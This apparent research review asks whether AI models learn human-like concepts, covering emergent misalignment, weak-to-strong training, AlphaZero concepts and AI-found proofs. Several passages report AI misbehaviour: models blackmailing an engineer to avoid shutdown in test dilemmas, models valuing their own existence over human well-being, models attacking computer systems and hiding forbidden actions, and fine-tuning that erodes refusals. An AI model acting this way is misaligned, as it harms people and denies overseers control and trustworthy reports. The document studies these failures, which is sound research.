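| Model | Parameters | Extra misalignment from insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 4 billion | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 30 billion | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 | 235 billion | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 1.5 |
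| Llama 3.3, instruction-tuned | 70 billion | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base version | 671 billion | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.7 |

The Qwen3 results support an effect of size. But the two Llama models, which are the same size, differ more than the smallest and largest Qwen3 models do, and the two DeepSeek models differ even more. A model's training before the experiment can evidently matter as much as its size.

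Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation might come from the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families. They chose a separate learning rate for each model, which could also matter a lot. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of its misalignment while preserving nearly all of its skill at the task.

When models were trained on reckless medical advice, the correlation with size rose to 0.90. This may overstate how much more broadly larger models generalize, because they might simply learn the bad advice more thoroughly, and the test questions are closely related to that advice. The correlation between size and a loss of general truthfulness, which is further from the training data, was 0.72.

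Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how broadly training changed its behavior. They trained eight open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on 13 datasets and tested each for eight kinds of bad behavior. They excluded questions on the same subject as the training data, which makes the test a better measure of breadth. Scores range from 0, if a model got no worse, to 1, if it became as bad as possible.

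| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

The rank correlation between size and score in this table is about −0.12, close to zero. The Gemma 3 models are practically tied, and the larger Qwen3 model did slightly better than the smaller one. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so small differences mean little.

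Some of the larger differences are also hard to interpret. Ministral lost several points of general ability, which may have inflated its score. Qwen3.8 hardly changed, possibly because its unusual design meant the fine-tuning could adjust the attention modules in only 16 of its 64 layers.

The two studies are compatible if the effect becomes consistent only above about 200 billion parameters, since Domingues and colleagues tested no models that large. Other evidence on smaller models is mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one study in which larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, tended to be less misaligned, though the trend wasn't statistically significant. In another, by Chua and colleagues, training on bad medical data made about 42% of answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 misaligned, compared with at most 9% from the 8-billion-parameter one. Domingues and colleagues saw a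 slight difference in the opposite direction between the same two models, so the effect of size may depend on the data.

Training can also have a related side effect that worsens with size, which is that models stop refusing harmful requests. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) repeatedly trained models to imitate their own safe answers to 20 harmful requests, after adding a harmless comment such as "Excellent" to the prompts. The share of other harmful requests that the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered rose from 31% to 97%. The problem worsened as model size increased from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. But a model that stops refusing hasn't necessarily learned a broader concept.

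Larger models may also need fewer examples to change their general behavior. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much training it took to correct untruthfulness and risky dispositions in Qwen2.5 models. By its estimates, doubling a model's size cuts the examples needed by about half for truthfulness and 30% for dispositions. This would make sense if larger models already had the relevant concepts. But much of the advantage on truthfulness disappeared when the target depended on how untruthful each model was initially, and faster learning doesn't by itself show broader generalization.

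### Narrow lessons in large models

Large models also learn narrow rules. The Tülu 3 assistants, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were fine-tuned on the same examples. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that all three had learned accidental patterns in those examples, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but there was no obvious trend with size.

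On reasoning tasks, size seems to help more. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) gave models of different sizes the same training. The larger ones tended to learn reasoning patterns that carried over to other tasks, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly imitated the surface form and gained little or got worse. The paper attributes the difference to capability, but the larger models were also the more capable ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of capability from that of size.

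The clearest evidence against a simple effect of scale comes from Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*. People who learn that robins have a certain kind of bone will readily assume that sparrows have it too, but not whales. To see whether language models generalize in the same way, the researchers invented eight entities and gave those in the same category some of the same properties. All the names were made up, so no model could have met the categories before. They mixed these facts into the models' ordinary training text, and stated one further property for a single entity. They then measured

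category effect = log *P*(property of a close relative) − average log *P*(property of a distant relative)

where both probabilities are for an entity that the training text had never linked to either property. A positive score means that the model extends properties within a category more than across categories.

The models generalized by category, but larger ones did so less. This held both for Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters and for OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion, although all of them received the same invented facts. The larger Pythia models also memorized individual facts faster, which Sobotka and colleagues suggest reduced the pressure to find the categories. By contrast, models that had already trained on a larger amount of ordinary text generalized more strongly, even though that text was unrelated to the invented categories.

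These models are tiny by current standards, but the result fits the first row of the toy calculation. The categories were new to every model, and a larger model could store the separate facts using little of its capacity instead of building the categories. Emergent misalignment is the opposite case, because any model trained on web text has already read about many villains. So scale may broaden what a model learns when a suitable concept already exists, and narrow it when the concept has to be built from a few examples. A large model trained as a shop assistant might then learn an unusual refund policy case by case, yet become dishonest in general after training on a few dishonest sales pitches.

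## Are the broader concepts the intended ones?

Training often strengthens a broad concept that a model already has. This helps if the model has the concept its trainers intend and training strengthens that concept rather than another.

Models have at least rough versions of many human concepts, but it isn't clear that larger models' concepts are closer to ours. In image models, similarity to human judgments doesn't rise with the number of parameters. In language models, similarity to brain activity usually rises with size, but some of the increase may be due to larger models' longer vectors. The content of the training data seems to matter a great deal for which concepts training selects. Training on examples that give reasons for good behavior has carried over to new situations much better than training on examples of good behavior alone, though not reliably.

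### Sorting pictures as people do

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared models with people using 1.46 million human answers to an odd-one-out task. People saw three pictures and chose the one that didn't belong, such as the candelabra in a set with a cat and a dog. They disagree on harder sets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of all the answers. A model's choice was the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar vectors. Random guessing would match 33% of the answers.

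Models with more parameters were no more human-like, and models that were better at classifying ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, were hardly more so (the correlation was 0.10). The training objective and data mattered more. The best models had learned from captioned images or from a very large labeled collection, and matched people 60–61.5% of the time after the team fitted a linear transformation to human answers. Scores were similar for captioned collections ranging from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, so more data of the same kind probably won't close the gap.

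The transformation can only reweight and mix what is already in a model's vectors, so its success suggests that the models had much of the information people use but weighted it differently. That is mildly encouraging, since it may be easier to strengthen a concept that a model represents weakly through further training than to add one it lacks. However, the transformation recovered some concepts, such as food and animals, much better than others, such as sports and royalty.

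This test mostly measures broad categories because, according to *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), the sets of three are random, so people usually compare very different things. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues therefore collected separate judgments at three levels of abstraction for *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024). The table shows how often models chose the same picture as most people, before and after extra training on human-like judgments.

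| Type of comparison | Agreement among people | Models before | Models after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broadly different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| Within one category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Across a category boundary | 89% | 70–94% | Up to 93% |

The models agreed least with people on the most abstract comparisons. One image classifier scored 36%, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colors or backgrounds. So a model can be good at recognizing lizards without grouping them with other animals. The general-purpose models Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle both text and images, roughly matched the better vision models or did only slightly better. Newer models have since overtaken both, so today's leading models may do better.

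For the extra training, the researchers fitted a teacher model to human judgments and had it label many new sets of pictures. Other models then learned to reproduce those labels. Training on the labels also made the models more similar to one another and, in 32 of 40 tests, better at classifying pictures from a single example of each class. The human hierarchy of concepts therefore seems useful and fairly easy to teach. This partly supports Wentworth's view that our concepts are useful to many kinds of learner, but these models hadn't found the hierarchy by themselves.

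### Language models and the brain

Researchers also use brain scans to compare models with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies, most of which give the same material to people and to a model. Researchers fit a linear map that predicts each person's brain activity from the model's vectors. The model's brain score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

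One study found that the score rises with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount. Two others found that larger models resemble the brain more. But larger models also have longer vectors, which gives the map more numbers to use. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors were equally long, the benefit of size shrank or reversed. The EPFL team found a similar problem with CKA.

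The similarity to the brain may also level off early. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, already scored close to the maximum. Models trained on billions of words predicted text better but were hardly more brain-like.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports a link between scale and similarity to the brain, though they grant that scale can't fully explain the similarity. Their conclusion seems a little generous given Lin and colleagues' result. Brain scores are also weak evidence of whether a model has a particular concept, such as honesty. In one study of morality, neither training on moral reasoning nor training on brain scans consistently made models more brain-like.

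### Do human-like concepts help a model learn values?

If a model groups actions as people do, feedback on one action should teach it the right lesson about others. Suppose an agent has learned how people rate some actions, and predicts ratings for new ones with

predicted ratings = *K*\*ᵀ *K*⁻¹ *y*

where *y* contains the known ratings relative to neutral, *K* contains the similarities among the rated actions, and *K*\* contains their similarities to the new actions. If the rated actions are unrelated to one another, the formula just adds up the known ratings, each weighted by its similarity to the new action.

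Say that people rate stealing a quarter at −40 and paying for a coffee at +30. How should the agent rate refusing to pay a taxi driver? With some invented similarities:

| How the agent groups actions | Similarity to stealing | Similarity to paying for coffee | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| By meaning, as people do | 0.7 | 0.1 | −25 |
| By shared words, such as "pay" | 0.1 | 0.7 | +17 |

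Both agents received the same feedback, but only the first would know to pay the driver.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten values, including morality, honesty and fairness, and other people rated how similar the actions were. The researchers then took similarity ratings from 20 language models and gave each set to a simple learning agent as its fixed measure of how similar the actions were. In each of 1,000 rounds, the agent chose from ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating. It practiced on 25 actions, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

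Agents with more human-like similarity ratings generally chose better among the unseen actions. Across the language models, similarity to human judgments correlated at 0.63 with the average morality of the actions chosen, 0.41 with their honesty and 0.35 with their fairness. The one exception was difficulty, where human-like ratings didn't help. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on the person.

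These correlations could arise because better language models are better in many ways at once. But when the researchers gradually moved each model's similarity ratings closer to the human ones, the agents improved, which is stronger evidence that more human-like ratings cause the improvement. The researchers also tested an agent that judged actions similar if their descriptions were about equally long. It chose immoral actions 438 times in 1,000 on the unseen set, compared with 18 times for an agent that used human similarity ratings.

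The link was much weaker when nine chatbots played the game themselves. Their similarity to people had a correlation of only 0.10 with reward, probably because they had already learned to avoid immoral actions and had little room to improve. Among the 20 language models, the more capable ones were not always more human-like. GPT-4 came first at 0.40, but a small multilingual sentence model scored 0.32, slightly ahead of a later version of GPT-4.

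The agents also learned from accurate ratings. If people had been fooled into rating a flattering lie highly, an agent that grouped actions the way people do would probably have learned to tell similar lies.

### Weak teachers and strong students

Feedback will contain more mistakes when models do work that people can't check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by having a weak model stand in for the human supervisor. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and measured

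share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is GPT-4's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

The approach assumes that the strong model already has the intended concept, so the labels only need to identify it. If so, the student should learn the task without copying all its teacher's mistakes. Students did this to a considerable extent on language tasks. When training also favored its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5. But students recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to what developers need from a reward model.

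A small model's mistakes may also be unusually hard for a large model to copy, because they are fairly haphazard. People's mistakes are more systematic, so a strong model trained by people might learn to predict them, and the experiment wouldn't reveal this. Researchers are still looking for better methods. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) mentions an experiment in which Claude searched for ways to use weak models as teachers.

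In *Generalization Analogies* (2023), Clymer and colleagues tested directly which rule reward models learn when several fit the training data, using 69 kinds of change between training and test data. The models didn't learn by default to judge whether an answer follows the instructions, and instead favored personas that resemble internet text. Methods that drew on the models' internal representations generalized better but still often failed to distinguish following instructions from other behavior. This is a clear case of training that selected a familiar concept instead of the intended one, but the models are now old, and the result doesn't show whether larger ones would learn the intended concept more reliably.

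### Teaching reasons as well as actions

The most encouraging evidence on selection comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Earlier Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Anthropic team tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4 not to behave like this, and measured how often it still did in three such dilemmas.

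| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

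The AI makes the same choice in the second and third rows, so the large difference between them probably comes from the explanations. An example of an AI declining to blackmail someone fits "behave ethically", but also much narrower rules about this type of situation. An explanation that mentions honesty or respect for rules fits those narrower rules less well.

The advice data in the last row gave the most striking result. In this data, the user has the dilemma and Claude only talks about it, whereas in the tests Claude has to act by itself. Yet training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the tests, and it led to the best overall result on a broader audit of misbehavior. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the tests would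 have thought the problem was solved.

The quality of the explanations mattered too. To produce the advice, Claude drafted answers and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%. The team also tried selecting good examples with Anthropic's preference model, a kind of reward model, but this worked worse than filtering out examples in which the AI misbehaved. The team thinks the preference model was not good at identifying proper behavior in these situations, which would make it another reward model that missed part of the intended concept.

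In separate experiments, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues think the original model treated the tests as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs often do in fiction. Misbehavior was indeed more common when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. On this account, the stories changed the model's general concept of an AI, which is the reverse of emergent misalignment.

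These results don't show that the model acquired exactly the intended concept. Claude did the rewriting, so "behave ethically" and "behave as Claude would approve of" fit the data about equally well. The trained models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, which suggests they hadn't fully adopted the character. The team experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models and has no systematic evidence on how the methods work at larger scales.

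Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give some evidence on scale in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the agents addressed only failures that researchers already know how to measure.

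Anthropic's interpretability team is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment rather than an experimental result, but the team investigates what goes wrong in Anthropic's latest models and has seen models attack real computer systems and try to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

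The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious kind of training generalized poorly, and they needed many attempts to find better methods. This suggests that training can select a broad and roughly correct concept, but that developers can't yet rely on it to do so. It may also become harder to check which concept a model has learned. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's stated reasons may be weaker evidence of the concept behind its actions.

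### Shared preferences that nobody intended

Agreement between models is hardest to treat as a good sign when it concerns their preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The models had to answer "A" or "B". The team asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, and calculated how often a model preferred each outcome.

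They then checked whether a single scale of value could explain a model's choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average value *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and fitted these to

*P*(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ([*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)] / √[*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)])

where Φ converts a standardized difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average values of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

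The fit improved as models got larger. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences less often formed cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, less than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. The preferences of more capable models were also more similar to one another.

No developer would want some of these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues report cases in which models valued their own existence above human well-being, or had preferences opposed to those of particular people. If these are real values, models can become more alike as they improve without getting closer to what their trainers intended. The similarity could come from shared training data, such as web text, or from similar later training.

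It's unclear, though, how much the answers reveal about values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the cultural preferences models express vary greatly with the presentation format, and that small changes in method can alter an evaluation's conclusions. Mazeika and colleagues allow for the order of the options, and larger models were more consistent across the wordings they tried. But a model that had to answer "A" or "B" had no option for valuing two people's lives equally, so a slight leaning could look like a firm preference.

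Part of the rise in decisiveness may also come from larger models understanding the question better. A weak model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time when the question is asked in both orders, so it appears indifferent. Consistency is also limited evidence of values, because a model that ranked outcomes by how favorably people write about them would have hardly any cycles, even if it wasn't inclined to bring any of them about.

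A better test would give models of several sizes the same choices in many formats, including some that allow a tie, and check whether their answers predict what they do when they can affect the outcome. Mazeika and colleagues did show that training can change the answers. They retrained one model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations the training hadn't covered. Developers may therefore be able to correct an unwanted preference once they find it, but similar models could easily share one that nobody has thought to ask about.

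## Do superhuman systems form concepts people lack?

Comparisons with human judgments can only detect concepts that people already have. A system that outperforms everyone at some task might also use concepts that nobody has named, as Olah's curve predicts for very capable models.

Superhuman systems find ideas that experts have missed. The ideas that experts have understood are mostly new combinations of familiar ones, and people can probably learn at least some of them. It's much less clear whether separately trained systems find the same ideas, which is what matters for convergence.

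### Chess concepts from self-play

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. It never saw a human game, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) showed that many human chess concepts could be read from its internal activity. This counts against the idea that AI systems share our concepts only because they learn from our data. But AlphaZero has the same task as human players, so the Umwelt view would also predict some overlap.

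Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that explores where the moves lead. For each position, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with lines that its search had rated as worse. They then looked for a vector *v* that solves

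minimize ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) for every move *t*

where *z*⁺(*t*) is the network's vector after *t* moves of the preferred line and *z*⁻(*t*) is its vector after *t* moves of a worse one. The inequality needs some margin, since *v* = 0 would otherwise satisfy it. As in a sparse autoencoder, minimizing ‖*v*‖₁ pushes most of the entries to zero.

Suppose the vectors have three entries. Over two moves, the preferred line gives (1, 4, 2) and (2, 5, 0), and the worse line gives (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3). Only the second entry is higher in the preferred line at both moves, so the solution uses that entry alone. If AlphaZero prefers a line because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses.

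To find advanced concepts, the team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. Many of the resulting vectors still represented known concepts or ideas that applied to only one position, so the team filtered the vectors twice.

The first filter kept only concepts that AlphaZero could teach to another AI, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. It trained on some of these positions, and the team tested it on others. Students learned much faster from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games.

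The second filter kept concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. The team ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions in each resulting set of vectors. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it better than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games, for every number they used. This removed another 27.1%, leaving less than 2% of the original candidates.

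This filter tests whether an idea appears in human play, but grandmasters may know ideas they rarely use. The concepts also came from positions in AlphaZero's games, which probably favored AlphaZero's directions.

### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions, and after that they tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without being told what the concepts were. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

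| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because if each concept's score changed by a whole number of puzzles, this pattern of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, rather than seven, though luck alone would still be an unlikely explanation.

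It's harder to tell whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or only that the answers to these puzzles tend to look strange. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but think it's less likely with players this experienced. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question. The researchers call the result a proof of concept, which seems right.

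One puzzle illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the advance, White would have been losing.

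Chess players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. But they usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate gain, whereas AlphaZero sacrificed its queen and went on quietly developing its pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it beforehand and two of four afterward.

Schut and colleagues suggest that people and AlphaZero may differ in which ideas they treat as relevant to a position. They admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. A grandmaster could therefore learn to find such moves without anyone being able to state the concept.

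These results are closer to Olah's idea of useful abstractions that take effort to learn than to Yudkowsky's claim that AI is utterly alien. But the filters kept only teachable concepts, so the study can't show whether AlphaZero also has concepts that people couldn't learn.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) provides tentative evidence that human concepts may matter less in the later stages of a strong chess model's processing. The researchers studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. The model's early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the center, with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They describe the deeper representations as alien. Accuracy might also fall because a network's last layers have to prepare its output and may discard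 information that is no longer needed.

### New words for machine concepts

The AlphaZero team taught with puzzles partly because they had no words for what they had found. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words to understand AI. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. People would use some of the new words to teach machines precise human concepts, and others to name machine concepts that people need to learn. A good word would be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative.

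Their experiments covered only the first kind. They taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied. These experiments show that new words can help control a model. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments don't show that the model has concepts we lack.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) adds a way to ask the model what a new word means. For one word, the researchers added a token, initialized its vector as a copy of the vector for "single", and trained it to make the model give incorrect answers. They then asked the model questions such as what kinds of responses the word describes, and had Gemini summarize the replies. The summary correctly described the behavior as giving incorrect answers, though not every question produced a useful reply for every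 word.

Training examples can fit more than one concept. Examples of wrong answers, for instance, also fit "joking" or "unhelpful", and the model's description of the word might reveal which concept the word had come to represent. But the description could be inaccurate, and a concept that people lack would be especially hard for the model to put into existing words.

### Did the proofs of 2026 need new concepts?

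Mathematics offers another test, because AI systems have recently proved statements that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In most cases that mathematicians have described in detail, the AI used known ideas in unexpected ways.

The clearest example is the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns polynomials whose values stay between 0 and 1. Such a polynomial is like a dial controlled by many switches, where each small group of switches adds or subtracts a fixed amount when all of them are on. According to the conjecture, if the dial's reading varies much, at least one switch must have a substantial effect by itself. If the conjecture is true, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers need.

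An AI system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running an Anthropic model, found the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the proof builds on ideas from Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang, David Reimer and others. Four researchers who had proved a special case in August went through the full proof and wrote an exposition of it. They say it draws on and extends several existing lines of work, which come together "in a rather magical way". Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that people would very likely have proved it eventually. The proof looks much like AlphaZero's chess, in that it combines familiar ideas in a way experts hadn't tried.

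The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 is harder to judge. Many of its tools are well known. Its central strategy comes from an argument by Stepanov for a simpler setting, and it uses theta lifts, a standard way of turning one highly symmetrical function into another. The unusual step is linking a great many of these lifts in a chain. Claude suggested the chain's length, which *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) puts at about √*x* lifts, where *x* is the size of the numbers under study. Numbers around a million would therefore need about 1,000 lifts.

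The neuroscientist Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell. With Claude's help, he mapped five computer-checked proofs onto 35 fields. The Riemann proof was spread across the most fields, equivalent to an even split among 12, and 29% of its links ran between fields, the highest share of the five. Zador cautions that he isn't a mathematician and that software did the sorting. Terence Tao had said in March that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas, and the map seems closer to the second.

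But few people could claim to understand the proof yet. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a written version would run to 60,000 pages, though Alpöge suspects most of it is unnecessary. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that understanding something means making it "fit in your brain", so that you could reproduce the result from the idea. A proof can fail this test because it is too long or because it depends on an unfamiliar concept. The Riemann proof is too long to pass now, and whether it also contains a new concept may not be clear until someone shortens it.

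An OpenAI result on a conjecture by Paul Erdős suggests why people might miss a combination of known ideas. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools weren't new, although their use in that area seems to have been. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics work, says the model didn't invent anything "fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard thinks people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. As with the grandmasters, people's expectations may have held them back more than any missing concept did.

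Two other cases look more like new ideas. In the first, Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes a ChatGPT proof that used a method that no human had thought of and that experts believe may have other uses. The second is OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. Proofs in this area often rely on a code, a way of writing information so that errors are easy to detect.

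The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for years, called the AI's code "completely new" and "alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). She wrote this on the night of the release, before people had had time to understand the proof, so the code may seem less strange once they do. She also thinks a proof using a more natural code may exist. If so, the strange code may reflect how this system happened to search rather than anything the problem requires.

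### New to people, or peculiar to one system?

Every strong system could learn a concept that people lack. To judge what such a concept means for convergence, we have to check whether other strong systems have it, as well as whether people do.

| | Other strong systems also find it | Only one system has it |
|---|---|---|
| People have it | Ordinary shared concept | One system happens to resemble us |
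| People lack it | Superhuman but shared, which fits convergence | Idiosyncratic, which counts against convergence |

The Platonic view allows for concepts in the bottom-left cell, since stronger systems might have learned more about the same reality. Wentworth's view also allows for them, up to a point. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's concepts much as his islanders would learn the concept of snow. The Umwelt view predicts more concepts in the bottom-right cell, at least for systems with different data and tasks.

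AlphaZero's ability to teach a concept to another AI doesn't show whether the concept is peculiar to AlphaZero. The student was an earlier copy of the same network, and work on subliminal learning shows that traits can pass much more easily between closely related models than between unrelated ones. The grandmasters' improvement is better evidence that the concepts aren't peculiar to AlphaZero, because a human brain shares no parameters with it.

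The closest thing to a direct comparison of separately trained systems came in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of the same conjecture within hours of each other. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number computed from a table in the same way as the determinant but without the minus signs. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, both proofs show that no method using only arithmetic operations can compute the permanent of large tables in polynomial time.

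The two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report from China's *Science and Technology Daily*. They also reach different results. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum number of operations for an *n* × *n* table as roughly

Anthropic: exp(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(*c* (log *n*)^(5/4))

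where *c* is a positive constant that can differ between the two. With an exponent of 1 in place of 4/3 or 5/4, the expression would be *n*^*c*, which is polynomial. Both systems therefore got just beyond polynomial growth, and Anthropic's got slightly further.

The overlap is only weak evidence of convergence. Both proofs use the permanent because the original conjecture is about it, and both systems had probably learned from much the same mathematical literature. The Cambridge researcher Tom Gur says the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques, so the proofs may contain new ideas. If mathematicians find the same new idea in both, that would be much stronger evidence that strong systems converge on concepts people lack.

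Chess would allow a cleaner test. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that still competes with the strongest programs. Researchers could fit a linear map between the two networks on ordinary positions, use it to translate AlphaZero's concept vectors, and check whether they also distinguish good plans from bad ones in Leela. Because the two programs have similar designs, success wouldn't show that every strong system finds these concepts. Failure would be stronger evidence that some don't, provided that the same map worked for familiar concepts.

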